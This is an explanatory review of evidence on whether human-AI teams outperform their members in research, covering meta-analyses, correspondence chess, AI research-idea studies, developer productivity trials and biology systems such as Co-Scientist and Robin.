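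A human-AI team can outperform both of its members even when the person is the weaker one. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested neuroscientists and three Llama 2 language models on pairs of research abstracts. The task was to pick the genuine abstract from each pair, in which the other abstract reported altered results. The models did slightly better than the experts, but adding an expert improved every combination of models, and an expert with one model did better than two models together. The benefit was no longer reliable when the researchers ignored how confident each member was.

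Yáñez and colleagues chose models that were only a little better than the experts, since a far better model might leave people with nothing to add. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the experiment cannot show whether neuroscientists would still improve on a current model. The method may stay useful for longer, because the experts never saw the AI's answers and so could not be misled by the models' mistakes.

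Another solution is to ask a second person. In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a person and a machine decide independently, and another person breaks the tie if they disagree. If the tie-breaker is right on 70 percent of the disputed questions in the example, the team scores 60 + 21 = 81 and beats the AI's 80. With the AI that scores 95, the same tie-breaker lowers the team's score to about 88. The method also cannot beat both the machine and a majority vote of people if people's decisions resemble the machine's much more than they resemble one another's, although this is very unlikely according to the paper.

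Shi, Christ and colleagues tested how well teams can do this with current models. They collected 3,957 questions that resemble the work of overseeing AI, such as judging whether a model is lying or whether an agent's plan is unsafe. Three people from an online work platform answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

The people were right on 62.5 percent of the questions and Claude Sonnet on 65.3 percent. Only the people were right on 12.7 percent, and only the model on 15.5 percent. A team that always picked the right side when only one was right would therefore score 78.0 percent. To beat the model, a team would have to pick correctly in just over 55 percent of those cases, which seems easy.

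The researchers tried 260 combinations of tasks, models, kinds of assistance and confidence signals, with several rules for choosing between the answers. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the teams scored on average 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sides. The confidence signals were too weak. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a random right answer than for a random wrong one about 73 percent of the time. For people, whose confidence was measured by how far the three of them agreed, the figure was 64 percent. Showing people the AI's suggestions first did not help the team much, partly because people then repeated more of the AI's errors.

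The gap between 65.3 and 78.0 percent is real, but people could probably add less on other tasks. The researchers looked for tasks on which a model scored below 70 percent, to leave room for improvement. Many tasks that laboratories already give to agents leave less room.

### Dividing the work instead of voting

So far, both members have answered the whole question, and the team has chosen between their answers. It can often do better by splitting the work. Suppose that a project succeeds only if both the design and the analysis are right. The scientist gets the design right 90 percent of the time and the analysis 60 percent. For the agent, the figures are 60 and 95 percent. If mistakes in the two steps are independent, the results are:

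- scientist alone: 54 percent
- agent alone: 57 percent
- perfect choice between their two finished projects: 80 percent
- scientist designs, agent analyzes: 86 percent

When either the human or the AI is better at design and the other is better at analysis, dividing a project between them produces better work than having each complete it alone and choosing the better version, even if the choice is always correct. The divided project combines the good design with the good analysis, whereas the two finished projects each have one bad part.

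Dividing the work matters even more when each member lacks an essential skill. If the scientist can't do the analysis at all and the agent can't do the design, neither can succeed alone, and choosing between their finished projects doesn't help. If each does the part it can do, the project still succeeds 86 percent of the time.

The calculation assumes that the team knows in advance which member is better at each step and that nothing goes wrong when work passes between them. Either assumption can fail in research, where a problem in the analysis often shows that the design was wrong. A team can misjudge its members' strengths or fail to notice that those strengths have changed.

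### How the human share shrank in chess

Chess players have worked with computers for decades, and their experience shows what can happen as the machine improves. A contributor to the forum discussion *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* recalls that in 2004, when computers were already much better than people, the grandmaster Peter Leko could still refute a computer-prepared line of play in a world championship game. According to ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, chess programs were so strong after 2005 that comparing them with the best human player was no longer relevant.

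People and engines still play together in correspondence chess, where players may use engines freely and take days or weeks over a move. Most games end in a draw because it is very hard to beat someone defending with an engine. According to a press report on Slashdot, 119 of 136 games in the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship were draws, and human error sometimes decides the others. In terms of the 100 questions, there are hardly any left that only the person gets right, but she can still wrongly overrule the engine.

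Near-perfect play on both sides would probably lead to a draw anyway, so the draws do not prove that people add nothing. The Spectator notes that matches between engines alone also produce few decisive games, so the Top Chess Engine Championship starts games from risky, unbalanced positions. To measure what people add, organizers would have to enter engines without human partners in the same tournament under the same time limits.

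Players say they now contribute mainly by preparing the opening. ChessBase describes this preparation as joint research by the person and the engine. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* recounts a game against the Russian champion Evgeny Lobanov in which a person thought of a new twelfth move well before play began. Contributors to the forum discussion say players also search opening books for mistakes that engines don't easily spot, and compare several engines whose weaknesses they know.

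People have largely stopped choosing individual chess moves and now help choose which positions are worth studying. This division of labor somewhat resembles that of a laboratory in which agents run the experiments and scientists choose the questions. But chess has fixed rules and a clear result, which makes it unusually easy for machines to master. It is therefore better evidence of what happens to a step of research once AI almost always gets it right than of how soon AI will become that reliable at other steps.

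### What the pooled experiments found

The best evidence on whether typical teams achieve synergy comes from the two meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues. The 2024 analysis covers 370 measured effects from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023 and tested people alone, AI alone and both together.

The teams did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than the better of their two members (g = −0.23). The 95 percent confidence interval for the second comparison ran from −0.39 to −0.07, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance. In the chemistry study from the first section, where the graders' marks had a standard deviation of 20 points, effects of this size would put the average team about 13 points above the scientist alone and about 5 points below the better of scientist and agent.

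Teams achieved synergy when people alone were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but fell well short of the AI's performance when the AI was better (g = −0.54). The overall average was below zero because the AI was better in 249 of the 370 comparisons.

Two tasks from an experiment by Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong illustrate the difference. The researchers used the same design, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy for both tasks:

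| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The meta-analysis doesn't report how often the human and the AI were both right, so we can only roughly estimate how well the teams chose between them when they disagreed. If their errors were independent and the teams never solved a case that both got wrong, the bird teams chose correctly in about 86 percent of the cases where only one was right, and needed 61 percent for synergy. The hotel teams chose correctly in only about 60 percent of such cases and needed 69 percent.

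Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but the pattern could arise without any difference in judgment. In more than 95 percent of the set-ups they studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. If people let the AI correct 60 percent of their mistakes and wrongly change 20 percent of the answers that only they had right, then, again assuming independent errors, they would finish about 4 points above the better member on birds and 1 point below it on hotel reviews. Whether the same habits help or hurt depends on whether the person making the final decision is usually right.

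This is a problem for teams in which a person approves or rejects the AI's answers, because as AI gets better at a task, the task moves from the group where teams gained to the group where they lost.

Teams did worse than their better member when participants chose among options or estimated a number (g = −0.27), and better when they created something, such as a text or a picture (g = 0.19). The difference between these two kinds of task was statistically significant, but only 34 effects came from creative tasks, and the gain on them could have been due to chance. Whether the AI explained its answers or displayed its confidence made no significant difference.

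Only three experiments divided the work in advance. In one, physical therapists gave an AI feedback on individual patients before it assessed them. Together they were right 93 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the therapists alone and 87 percent for the AI alone. In another, an AI classified images when it estimated that it would do better than a person, and left the rest to people. Together they scored 84 percent, compared with 67 percent for people alone and 75 percent for the AI alone. In the third, people edited summaries that an AI had written. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for summaries people wrote alone and 4.7 for the AI's unedited ones. The average effect of dividing the work was positive, at 0.22, but three experiments are too few to rule out a loss.

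### The 2026 update

The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis mostly used older kinds of AI. AutoAnalysis, the October 2026 update, covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the 2024 one, but the results are similar. In the update, Vaccaro and colleagues found a g of 0.53 for augmentation and −0.35 for synergy. With that synergy estimate, the team in the chemistry example would score 7 points lower than its better member. Without eight experiments they flagged as outliers, the g for synergy was −0.20, still a statistically significant loss.

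The 2024 study found that average synergy rose from −0.56 in papers from 2020 to 0.11 in papers from 2023, although the 2023 figure was not clearly different from zero. If teams had kept getting better at using AI, the update should have found a positive average, but it did not.

This evidence is weaker than its size suggests. The 171 effects that can show synergy come from only 54 experiments, about half as many as in the 2024 study. Researchers who test the AI alone may also study different kinds of tasks from those who don't.

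Teams that divided the work did better on both augmentation and synergy than teams that did not. This fits the arithmetic, and it is the most useful finding for a laboratory deciding how to organize a project. But the researchers call their comparisons between kinds of experiment exploratory. They examined one feature at a time, so the experiments that divided the work may also have had more suitable tasks or better participants. They also did not correct for the number of features. The p-value for divided work and synergy was 0.031, and about one in 20 irrelevant features will have a p-value below 0.05 by chance.

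AutoAnalysis is itself an example of delegated research. People wrote the plan, and AI agents searched for papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. The agents selected 420 papers from 15,495 records. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, in what they call a sanity check. A separate agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90 percent of the decisions on titles and abstracts and 83 percent of those on full papers. It found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size in 30 papers. Even if it missed nothing, finding no errors in a sample of 30 is compatible with errors in up to about 10 percent of papers.

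Agreement between models is also weak evidence that they are right. In their audit of research on human-AI teams, Shi, Wang and colleagues had a language model sort papers four times. All four runs agreed on whether a paper belonged in the analysis in 53 cases, but 32 percent of these decisions differed from the labels based on the full text. The audit's similarity to the 2024 results, which people compiled by hand, is more reassuring, because a badly broken pipeline would be unlikely to reproduce them.

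### How far these results apply to research

The experiments provide little evidence about long projects. In the 2024 study, 336 of the 370 effects came from tasks in which people chose among options or estimated a number, and some experiments tested people on as few as 15 images. A scientist who spends months with an agent can learn where it fails and divide the work differently, but she may also grow careless or lose practice. AutoAnalysis does not establish the effects on learning or on the skills people retain. Experiments in which scientists build theories with AI come closer to real research.

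The averages also combine very different arrangements, so they cannot predict how a particular laboratory will fare. In both meta-analyses, more than 90 percent of the variation in results reflected real differences between experiments rather than sampling error.

AutoAnalysis also includes only peer-reviewed experiments, and because peer review takes time, many of them tested models that laboratories no longer use. Newer models may be so much better that people have less to add, as happened in chess. They may also be better at working with people, for instance by recognizing when to ask for help.

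The most important omission for science is tasks that neither side can do alone. The 2024 study included only experiments that reported separate scores for the person and the AI, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that this left out tasks that one or both could not perform without the other. AutoAnalysis still requires a score for the person alone. Yet dividing the work helps most on such tasks, as in the project that succeeded 86 percent of the time although both members scored zero alone. The average effect can therefore be negative across tasks that at least one member could already do, even if teams make large gains on problems neither could solve. To show such a gain, researchers would have to give the same problem, with the same time and tools, to scientists alone and to agents alone, and find that both failed where the team succeeded.

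## Experiments with scientists and research tasks

None of the experiments closest to real research fully compares scientists alone, agents alone and teams of both on the same open question. Some compare people against language models but never have them work together. Others compare people with and without AI but don't test AI alone. In the experiment closest to a three-way comparison, a person picks from ideas a model produced, which is a small part of collaboration.

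### Research ideas on paper and in practice

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared three sets of 49 ideas for new ways of prompting language models. The first set came from 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. The second came from an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which generated 4,000 short ideas on each of the same topics, discarded near-copies, and ranked the roughly 200 that remained. For the third, Si chose the best of the agent's ideas by hand. A model then rewrote every proposal in the same style, and 79 experts scored them without knowing their origin.

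| Average score (1 to 10) | Experts' ideas | AI ideas, AI's choice | AI ideas, a person's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |

Reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the experts' ideas, and the result held in all three statistical tests. The agent alone scored about the same overall as the experts, and human selection raised its score by half a point, or about 0.4 standard deviations.

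Synergy would produce this pattern, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers tested the two AI sets against the experts' ideas but not against each other, and 17 ideas appeared in both. One person did all the selecting. The experts probably did not submit their best ideas, since 37 of the 49 thought of theirs on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43 percent of their past ideas. The study therefore compared an expert's ordinary idea with the best of several thousand from the agent.

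The reviewers' scores were unreliable. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups and checked whether both groups ranked the same ideas near the top and bottom. The groups agreed 56 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Reviewers of finished papers at a large AI conference in 2021 agreed 66 percent of the time.

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested ideas from experts and from an AI by having 43 researchers carry them out, each with one randomly assigned idea. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

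| Average score (1 to 10) | Experts' ideas, on paper | Experts' ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

From the first round of review to the second, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the experts' on every measure used in both. The experts' final lead is less certain. It looks significant if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about AI ideas. If each project counts once, with a single score, the lead could be due to chance.

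Part of the drop in the AI ideas' scores may also be due to chance. The 24 AI ideas that researchers carried out had averaged 5.4 as written proposals, while the full set of the agent's top-ranked ideas had averaged 4.8. If those 24 scored higher only because their first reviewers were generous, a second group of reviewers would have scored them lower anyway. But this could explain at most about 0.6 points, and the AI ideas fell 1.3 points further than the experts' ideas did.

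A better explanation is that reviewers have to guess whether a proposal will work, and they often gave the AI ideas the benefit of the doubt. Once they saw results, they noticed that a method barely improved on a simple alternative, or had not been compared with a strong one. Six of the AI proposals also included large studies with human raters, which the researchers carrying them out replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. When those six were excluded, scores for the AI ideas still fell more than scores for the human ideas.

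On most measures, an idea's score on paper was only weakly related to its score after execution. A scientist who picks the most promising of an agent's proposals may therefore be picking the ones that read best, which makes the half-point gain from human selection look less valuable.

The trial could not show how well a scientist and an agent develop an idea together, because its rules did not allow changes to the proposed method. A scientist collaborating with the agent could have revised or dropped a weak idea after the first week of disappointing results. Both experiments also used a model from 2024 and covered only prompting methods, which are cheap and quick to test.

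### Theories from individuals and crowds

An AI's ideas can each be good but together cover a narrower range than a scientific community's. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) therefore compares the whole distribution of models' ideas with the distribution of ideas in human-written papers. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a narrower range makes a crowd's predictions worse.

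Researchers gave 13 senior social scientists, 60 doctoral researchers and 25 language models the same survey about which features of an academic paper predict that its title or abstract will discuss racial or gender inequality. From a list of 13 features, including the field, the number of authors and the estimated share of women among them, participants chose the five they thought would matter most. They predicted the direction of each effect and wrote a theory to explain it. They also chose three pairs of features that they expected to matter in combination. Participants then saw the real patterns, which the researchers had found by applying machine learning to a large collection of papers, and could revise their theories.

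A prediction earned one point for each correct feature with the correct direction and lost one for each correct feature with the wrong direction. The score was the total divided by the number of choices. Random guessing would average 0, and a perfect prediction would score 1.

| Prediction | Average person | Average model | People pooled | Models pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
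| Gender, single features | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
| Race, pairs | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |
| Gender, pairs | −0.005 | −0.013 | −0.009 | −0.017 |

The average model did much better than the average person on pairs of features for race and slightly better on single features for gender. Pooling reversed the order on single features. For race, the pooled people beat the pooled models by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. The other differences between the two pools could plausibly be due to chance.

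Li and colleagues define the aggregation gain as the score of a crowd's averaged prediction minus the average score of its members. For race and single features, the gain was 0.17 for people and 0.06 for models.

Averaging scientists' answers can raise the score when their choices differ. Suppose the five correct features are A, B, C, D and E, all with positive effects. One scientist chooses A, B, C and two wrong features. Another chooses C, D, E and two different wrong features. Each scores 0.6. Their average gives full weight to C and half weight to each of the other eight features. The researchers score such averages by cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction. This average scores 0.77, an aggregation gain of 0.17. If the two scientists had made identical choices, their average would also have scored 0.6, with no gain.

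Because everyone makes the same number of choices, the pooled score follows from a simple formula:

pooled score = average individual score / √s

Here s is the average similarity between predictions in the crowd, including each prediction's perfect similarity with itself. In the example, s is 0.6. In the race task, s is about 0.50 for the people and 0.77 for the models, and these values reproduce both pooled scores in the table.

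This way of scoring therefore rewards disagreement automatically, as long as the average member does better than chance, so the finding that diverse crowds gained more from pooling follows mostly from the arithmetic. The experiment did show that the people disagreed much more than the models, partly because of which models were chosen. Fourteen of the 25 were versions of ChatGPT or Claude, and some were the same model on a different setting. Li and colleagues also added the analysis of aggregation gain after registering their study plan.

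The researchers did not test a crowd that mixed people with models, but they suggest that several scientists with one strong model might outperform any other combination. According to the formula, a pool that gave people and models equal weight in the race task would beat the people alone only if the average similarity between a person's choices and a model's were below about 0.37. The similarity between two people's choices was 0.49, so the models would have to differ from people more than people differ from one another. Giving the models less weight would make the condition easier to meet. The survey data are public, so checking this would not require another experiment. However, averaging separate answers would not show what people and models can do when they discuss a problem.

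### Elaborate theories and better theories

The models also wrote more elaborate theories. Before they saw the results, their explanations for race averaged 273 words, compared with 126 for people, and their causal diagrams contained about five unobserved causes instead of two. Two professors who did not know who had written the theories rated the models' work higher. GPT-5.5, acting as a judge, also rated it higher. Versions of GPT-5.5 had taken part, but its ratings agreed closely with the professors'.

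GPT-5.5 tended to rate more elaborate theories higher, but their predictions were no more accurate. Some of the models' advantage in the ratings may therefore have come from detail that did not improve the predictions. This is a problem for a scientist deciding whether an agent's theory is worth three months of work, because reading a proposal is a poor substitute for testing it, as was also the case with the research ideas.

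People and models also revised their explanations differently after seeing the results. The models changed the meaning of their explanations 42 percent more than people did. People made larger changes when their predictions had been more wrong, whereas the models changed about as much when their predictions had been good as when they had been bad. When an agent extensively rewrites its theory, that is therefore little evidence that the first one had failed. A scientist working with the agent would do better to ask which prediction was wrong and whether the new theory accounts for it.

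The task was much narrower than building a theory usually is. Participants had to choose from a fixed list of variables, and half finished in a little over two hours. Only 17 of the 73 had published on racial or gender inequality. On pairs of features for gender, where almost everyone did no better than chance, those 17 scored 0.118 and the others −0.042. This might mean that expertise matters most on hard questions, but it is one of several comparisons, and Li and colleagues treat it as exploratory.

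### AI feedback on scientists' own papers

*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could affect papers that scientists were already writing, whereas the experiments described so far gave scientists set tasks. The trial covered 31,020 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from 150 fields. For a randomly chosen half, the authors received an email with a link to AI-written comments on their paper, suggestions for other titles and a grammar check. The other authors received nothing. The trial therefore compared people working alone with people who had AI feedback, and did not test AI alone.

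Over the next month, authors who had been offered feedback posted 0.044 revised versions per paper, and the others posted 0.039. This is a relative increase of 12.55 percent, or about one extra revision for every 200 papers and just under 80 across the whole feedback group. The effect on authors who read the comments may have been larger, since the average includes those who never opened the link.

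Counting revisions doesn't show whether the papers improved. An author posts one new version whether they corrected a faulty proof, fixed a spelling mistake, or added a pointless experiment because the AI suggested it. An author who realizes from the feedback that the paper is hopeless, and gives up on it, posts none. Wang and colleagues compared the old and new texts and found signs of more changes to the content, such as the discussion of novelty, but these were only tendencies. To measure quality, independent experts would have to compare the final papers from both groups without knowing which authors had received feedback.

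The advice itself may also be flawed. Research cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* reports that AI reviews focus too much on technical validity and give novelty less attention than expert reviewers do. The comparison group also received no email, so some authors who did get one may have revised their papers simply because it reminded them that the papers existed. The researchers considered sending the comparison group an email without feedback, but feared that recipients would dismiss it as spam.

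The extra revisions came mainly from less established authors. The relative increase was 18.9 percent for early-career authors, 20.2 percent for those with a low h-index (a measure of how many widely cited papers a researcher has written), and 19.9 percent where none of the contacted authors worked in an English-speaking country. The effects for more established authors and for those in English-speaking countries were not distinguishable from zero. One explanation could be that researchers with fewer well-placed colleagues gain more from free feedback. But these results do not prove that the groups differ, because the estimates for the more established and English-speaking groups may just be imprecise.

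Receiving one message of AI feedback also had a small effect on authors' later writing habits. Among authors who had hardly used AI in their writing before, a detection program estimated that AI wrote 15.0 percent of the text in the feedback group's abstracts over the following year, compared with 14.2 percent in the other group. The feedback came from models available in early 2024, when many researchers had little experience with such tools, so a similar trial today would probably find a different effect.

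### Novices in a physical laboratory

AI advice is harder to use when the work is physical. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) followed 153 people with little laboratory experience for eight weeks as they attempted a series of biology procedures without human guidance. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025.

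Access to the models made no significant difference to the main outcome. Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2 percent) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial could not rule out a sizeable effect. The true success rate with models could plausibly have been anywhere from a quarter of the other group's rate to more than two and a half times that rate. Participants with models tended to get further through the individual steps, so the AI may have been more helpful for starting tasks than for finishing them.

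This trial did not need an AI-alone condition, because a language model without a robot cannot handle laboratory equipment and would have scored zero. Participants with AI would therefore have shown synergy if they had done better than those without it, but they did not do better on the main outcome.

The result provides little evidence about experienced biologists, who need less basic guidance and are more likely to notice when advice is wrong. It suggests that participants faced obstacles besides not knowing what to do. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos can show movements that are hard to describe.

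Hong and colleagues also asked participants how useful they thought the models were. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had the models became less convinced that the models helped, while those without them became more convinced that they would have helped.

### Speed and the shortage of people who will work without AI

People can be wrong about how much AI helps them, even in work they know well. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 programmers working on software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to shorten them by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by about 20%.

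The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, because the programmers used tools from the first half of 2025, before coding agents became common. Their mistake about how much time they saved is still relevant, because many claims about faster research rest on researchers' own estimates of their time savings.

METR, where Becker and colleagues worked, started a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The results, which METR (2026) published in February, suggested that AI sped up the work, but neither group's result was clearly different from zero. Ten programmers from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI (95 percent confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the 47 new ones took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

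METR does not trust these estimates and thinks the true gain was probably larger. Programmers had to submit each task before they knew whether they could use AI on it, and 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

Leaving out such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that each take 5 hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. All ten take 65 hours without AI and 47 with it, a saving of 28 percent. If the programmer submits only the nine ordinary tasks to the trial, the measured saving is zero.

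Other programmers refused to take part, and METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made working without AI even less attractive. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Participants who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took, because they worked on something else while they waited. Some participants also reported that their code quality or amount of testing differed between the two conditions, so the work would not have been equivalent even if the time had been measured accurately.

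Surveys don't require recruiting people to work without AI, but respondents can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed can increase more than value if AI mostly speeds up less important tasks, or makes it easy to do things that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group it examined, possibly because they knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been.

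The same difficulties would affect a trial that compared scientists, agents and teams on open research questions. It would need scientists willing to work without AI for the whole project, and those who benefit most from AI would be the least willing. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, and tasks that the experimenters choose in advance so that participants cannot withhold any. Both changes would make the comparison with people working alone more reliable. But a short experiment gives scientists little time to learn how to work with an agent, and a fixed task prevents them from choosing the question, which is one of the parts of research where human judgment may matter most.

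## Joint discoveries reported in biology

The best-documented cases of scientists working with agents on their own questions come from biology. In May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two systems, Co-Scientist from Google DeepMind and Robin from the research organisation FutureHouse. Nature Asia's *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026) reported that both teams want a scientist to be involved at all times.

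People chose the question and did the laboratory work in every case below, but the rest of the work varied:

| Case | Who proposed the hypothesis | How errors or gaps came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia drugs (Co-Scientist) | Agents; cancer specialists helped choose which drugs to test | Tests on cells |
| Liver scarring (Co-Scientist) | Agents, and a scientist for comparison | Tests on laboratory-grown liver tissue |
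| Bacterial gene transfer (Co-Scientist) | Agents, after people had reached the same answer | People's earlier experiments |
| Blindness drug (Robin) | Agents | Tests on cells; people also checked the data analysis |
| Data analysis (Kosmos) | Agents | A scientist noticed an overlooked data column |
| Enzyme system (Claude) | Agents | Peer review still to come; another group disputes the credit |

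### How Co-Scientist ranks its ideas

Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that all run on Google's Gemini models. A scientist gives Co-Scientist a research goal, and a supervisor agent divides the work among the others. A generation agent proposes hypotheses from the scientific literature, and a proximity agent groups similar ones so that the search covers more ground. A reflection agent reviews them for correctness, quality and novelty. A ranking agent runs a tournament between the hypotheses, and an evolution agent combines and refines the winners, which compete again. Finally, a meta-review agent draws lessons from the tournament debates and writes a proposal for the scientist.

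The tournament uses Elo ratings, which chess players know. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), each new hypothesis starts at 1,200 points, and the top-ranked ones meet in pairs in a simulated scientific debate. In the usual Elo formula, a hypothesis with rating A beats one with rating B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((B−A)/400))

A hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76 percent of the time. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was unexpected. If the winner can take at most 32 points, the favorite would gain 8 by winning and the lower-rated hypothesis would gain 24. With ratings, the system needs to compare only some of the 19,900 possible pairs among 200 hypotheses.

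A highly rated hypothesis can still be false, because the rating reflects how often a language model preferred it. If the model favors elegant mechanisms, more debates will make the ranking more stable but not more accurate. Google DeepMind says the system uses most of its computation to check claims against papers and databases, including one of known proteins. These checks can catch a false statement about a protein, but they can't establish whether an untested drug will work. Scientists can also add their own reviews, which then influence the ranking. Even so, Si and colleagues found that the scores of research ideas on paper only weakly predicted their results, which is a reason to treat the top-ranked hypothesis as a candidate for testing.

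### Drugs for leukaemia

One of the first tests of Co-Scientist was to find existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive cancer of the white blood cells. Cancer specialists helped pick five of its suggestions for laboratory testing, and three reduced the survival of leukaemia cells. One was binimetinib, which doctors already use against melanoma. The researchers also looked for candidates without earlier evidence against this leukaemia, and one of them, KIRA6, also worked on leukaemia cells.

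The result of three out of five is hard to judge without a comparison, because many cancer drugs kill cancer cells in a dish and the specialists may have removed the worst suggestions. A useful comparison would have been five drugs that the same specialists chose without the system, tested on the same cells. According to the *Nature* paper, which also covers combinations of drugs, the treatments would still need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment.

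### Targets for liver scarring

Liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, contributes to about a million deaths a year. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist for testable hypotheses about the role of epigenomic changes, which alter gene activity without altering the DNA sequence. The researchers had therefore already narrowed the search considerably. In PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, the team said it had given the system a single prompt for the data in the paper. The liver study also includes a small comparison with a scientist.

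Co-Scientist suggested blocking three kinds of protein: HDACs, BRD4 and DNMT1. Gary Peltz, one of the study's authors, chose two other targets after reading the literature. One of them, EZH2, looked promising because drugs against it had reduced liver fibrosis in two mouse models. The team then tested drugs against all five targets on organoids, tiny pieces of liver tissue grown from human stem cells.

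| Target | Chosen by | Result in organoids |
|---|---|---|
| HDACs | Co-Scientist | Less scarring, no toxicity at the dose used |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | Less scarring with all three drugs tested |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | No reduction in scarring, and toxic to cells |
| EZH2 | Scientist | No reduction in scarring |
| SMARCA2/4 | Scientist | No reduction in scarring |

Two of Co-Scientist's three targets worked, and neither of Peltz's two did. Five targets are too few to show that Co-Scientist is better at choosing them. If the two successes had been distributed at random among the five targets, both would have been Co-Scientist's 30 percent of the time. The comparison also included only one scientist, and it cannot show synergy because Peltz and Co-Scientist never chose targets together.

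The drug against HDACs was vorinostat, an approved cancer treatment. It also reduced the changes in DNA packaging that the scarring signal had caused by 91 percent. However, researchers had already proposed BRD4 as a target for treating liver fibrosis in 2015, after a drug against it reduced scarring in mice. Co-Scientist's achievement was to pick two good targets from a large literature, which is useful to a laboratory that can test only a few.

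Co-Scientist also suggested measuring gene activity in single cells to see how the drugs acted, and Guan and colleagues did so for more than 600,000 cells. Its agents contributed to the design of the experiment as well as to the hypothesis, while people had to run the experiment and interpret the results.

### The bacterial hypothesis that people had already confirmed

Co-Scientist's best-known case concerns how genes move between bacterial species. Viruses that infect bacteria have a head, which holds their DNA, and a tail, which attaches to the host. Some stretches of bacterial DNA can make their own heads but not tails. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how nearly identical stretches had reached many different species, since a tail usually attaches to only a narrow range of hosts.

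The researchers had found the answer in experiments but had not yet published it. The heads can join tails from different viruses, and each kind of tail gives access to different bacteria. The researchers gave Co-Scientist the question, some background and earlier papers, and its top-ranked hypothesis was the one they had confirmed.

The system could not have looked up the result, because it was unpublished. But the material it received included a 2023 paper from the Imperial group, which reported that these stretches of DNA take tails from viruses to spread. The system still had to infer that the tails could come from viruses of different species. The scientists had been slow to make this inference, but it was a much smaller step than calling it a solved mystery suggests.

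PsyPost adds in its headline that the mystery "took humans a decade." Co-Scientist took about two days, but the two periods cover different work. The scientists spent much of that decade discovering the phenomenon and running experiments, and this work was needed to know that the top-ranked hypothesis was right. A fair comparison would measure how long scientists with the same background papers took to propose the same idea.

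### How Robin found a drug for an eye disease

Co-Scientist did most of its work in these cases before the experiments began. Robin also analyzes the results and uses them to propose the next experiment. FutureHouse's *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* describes Robin as a workflow that connects specialized agents. Crow and Falcon search the literature, and Finch analyzes data.

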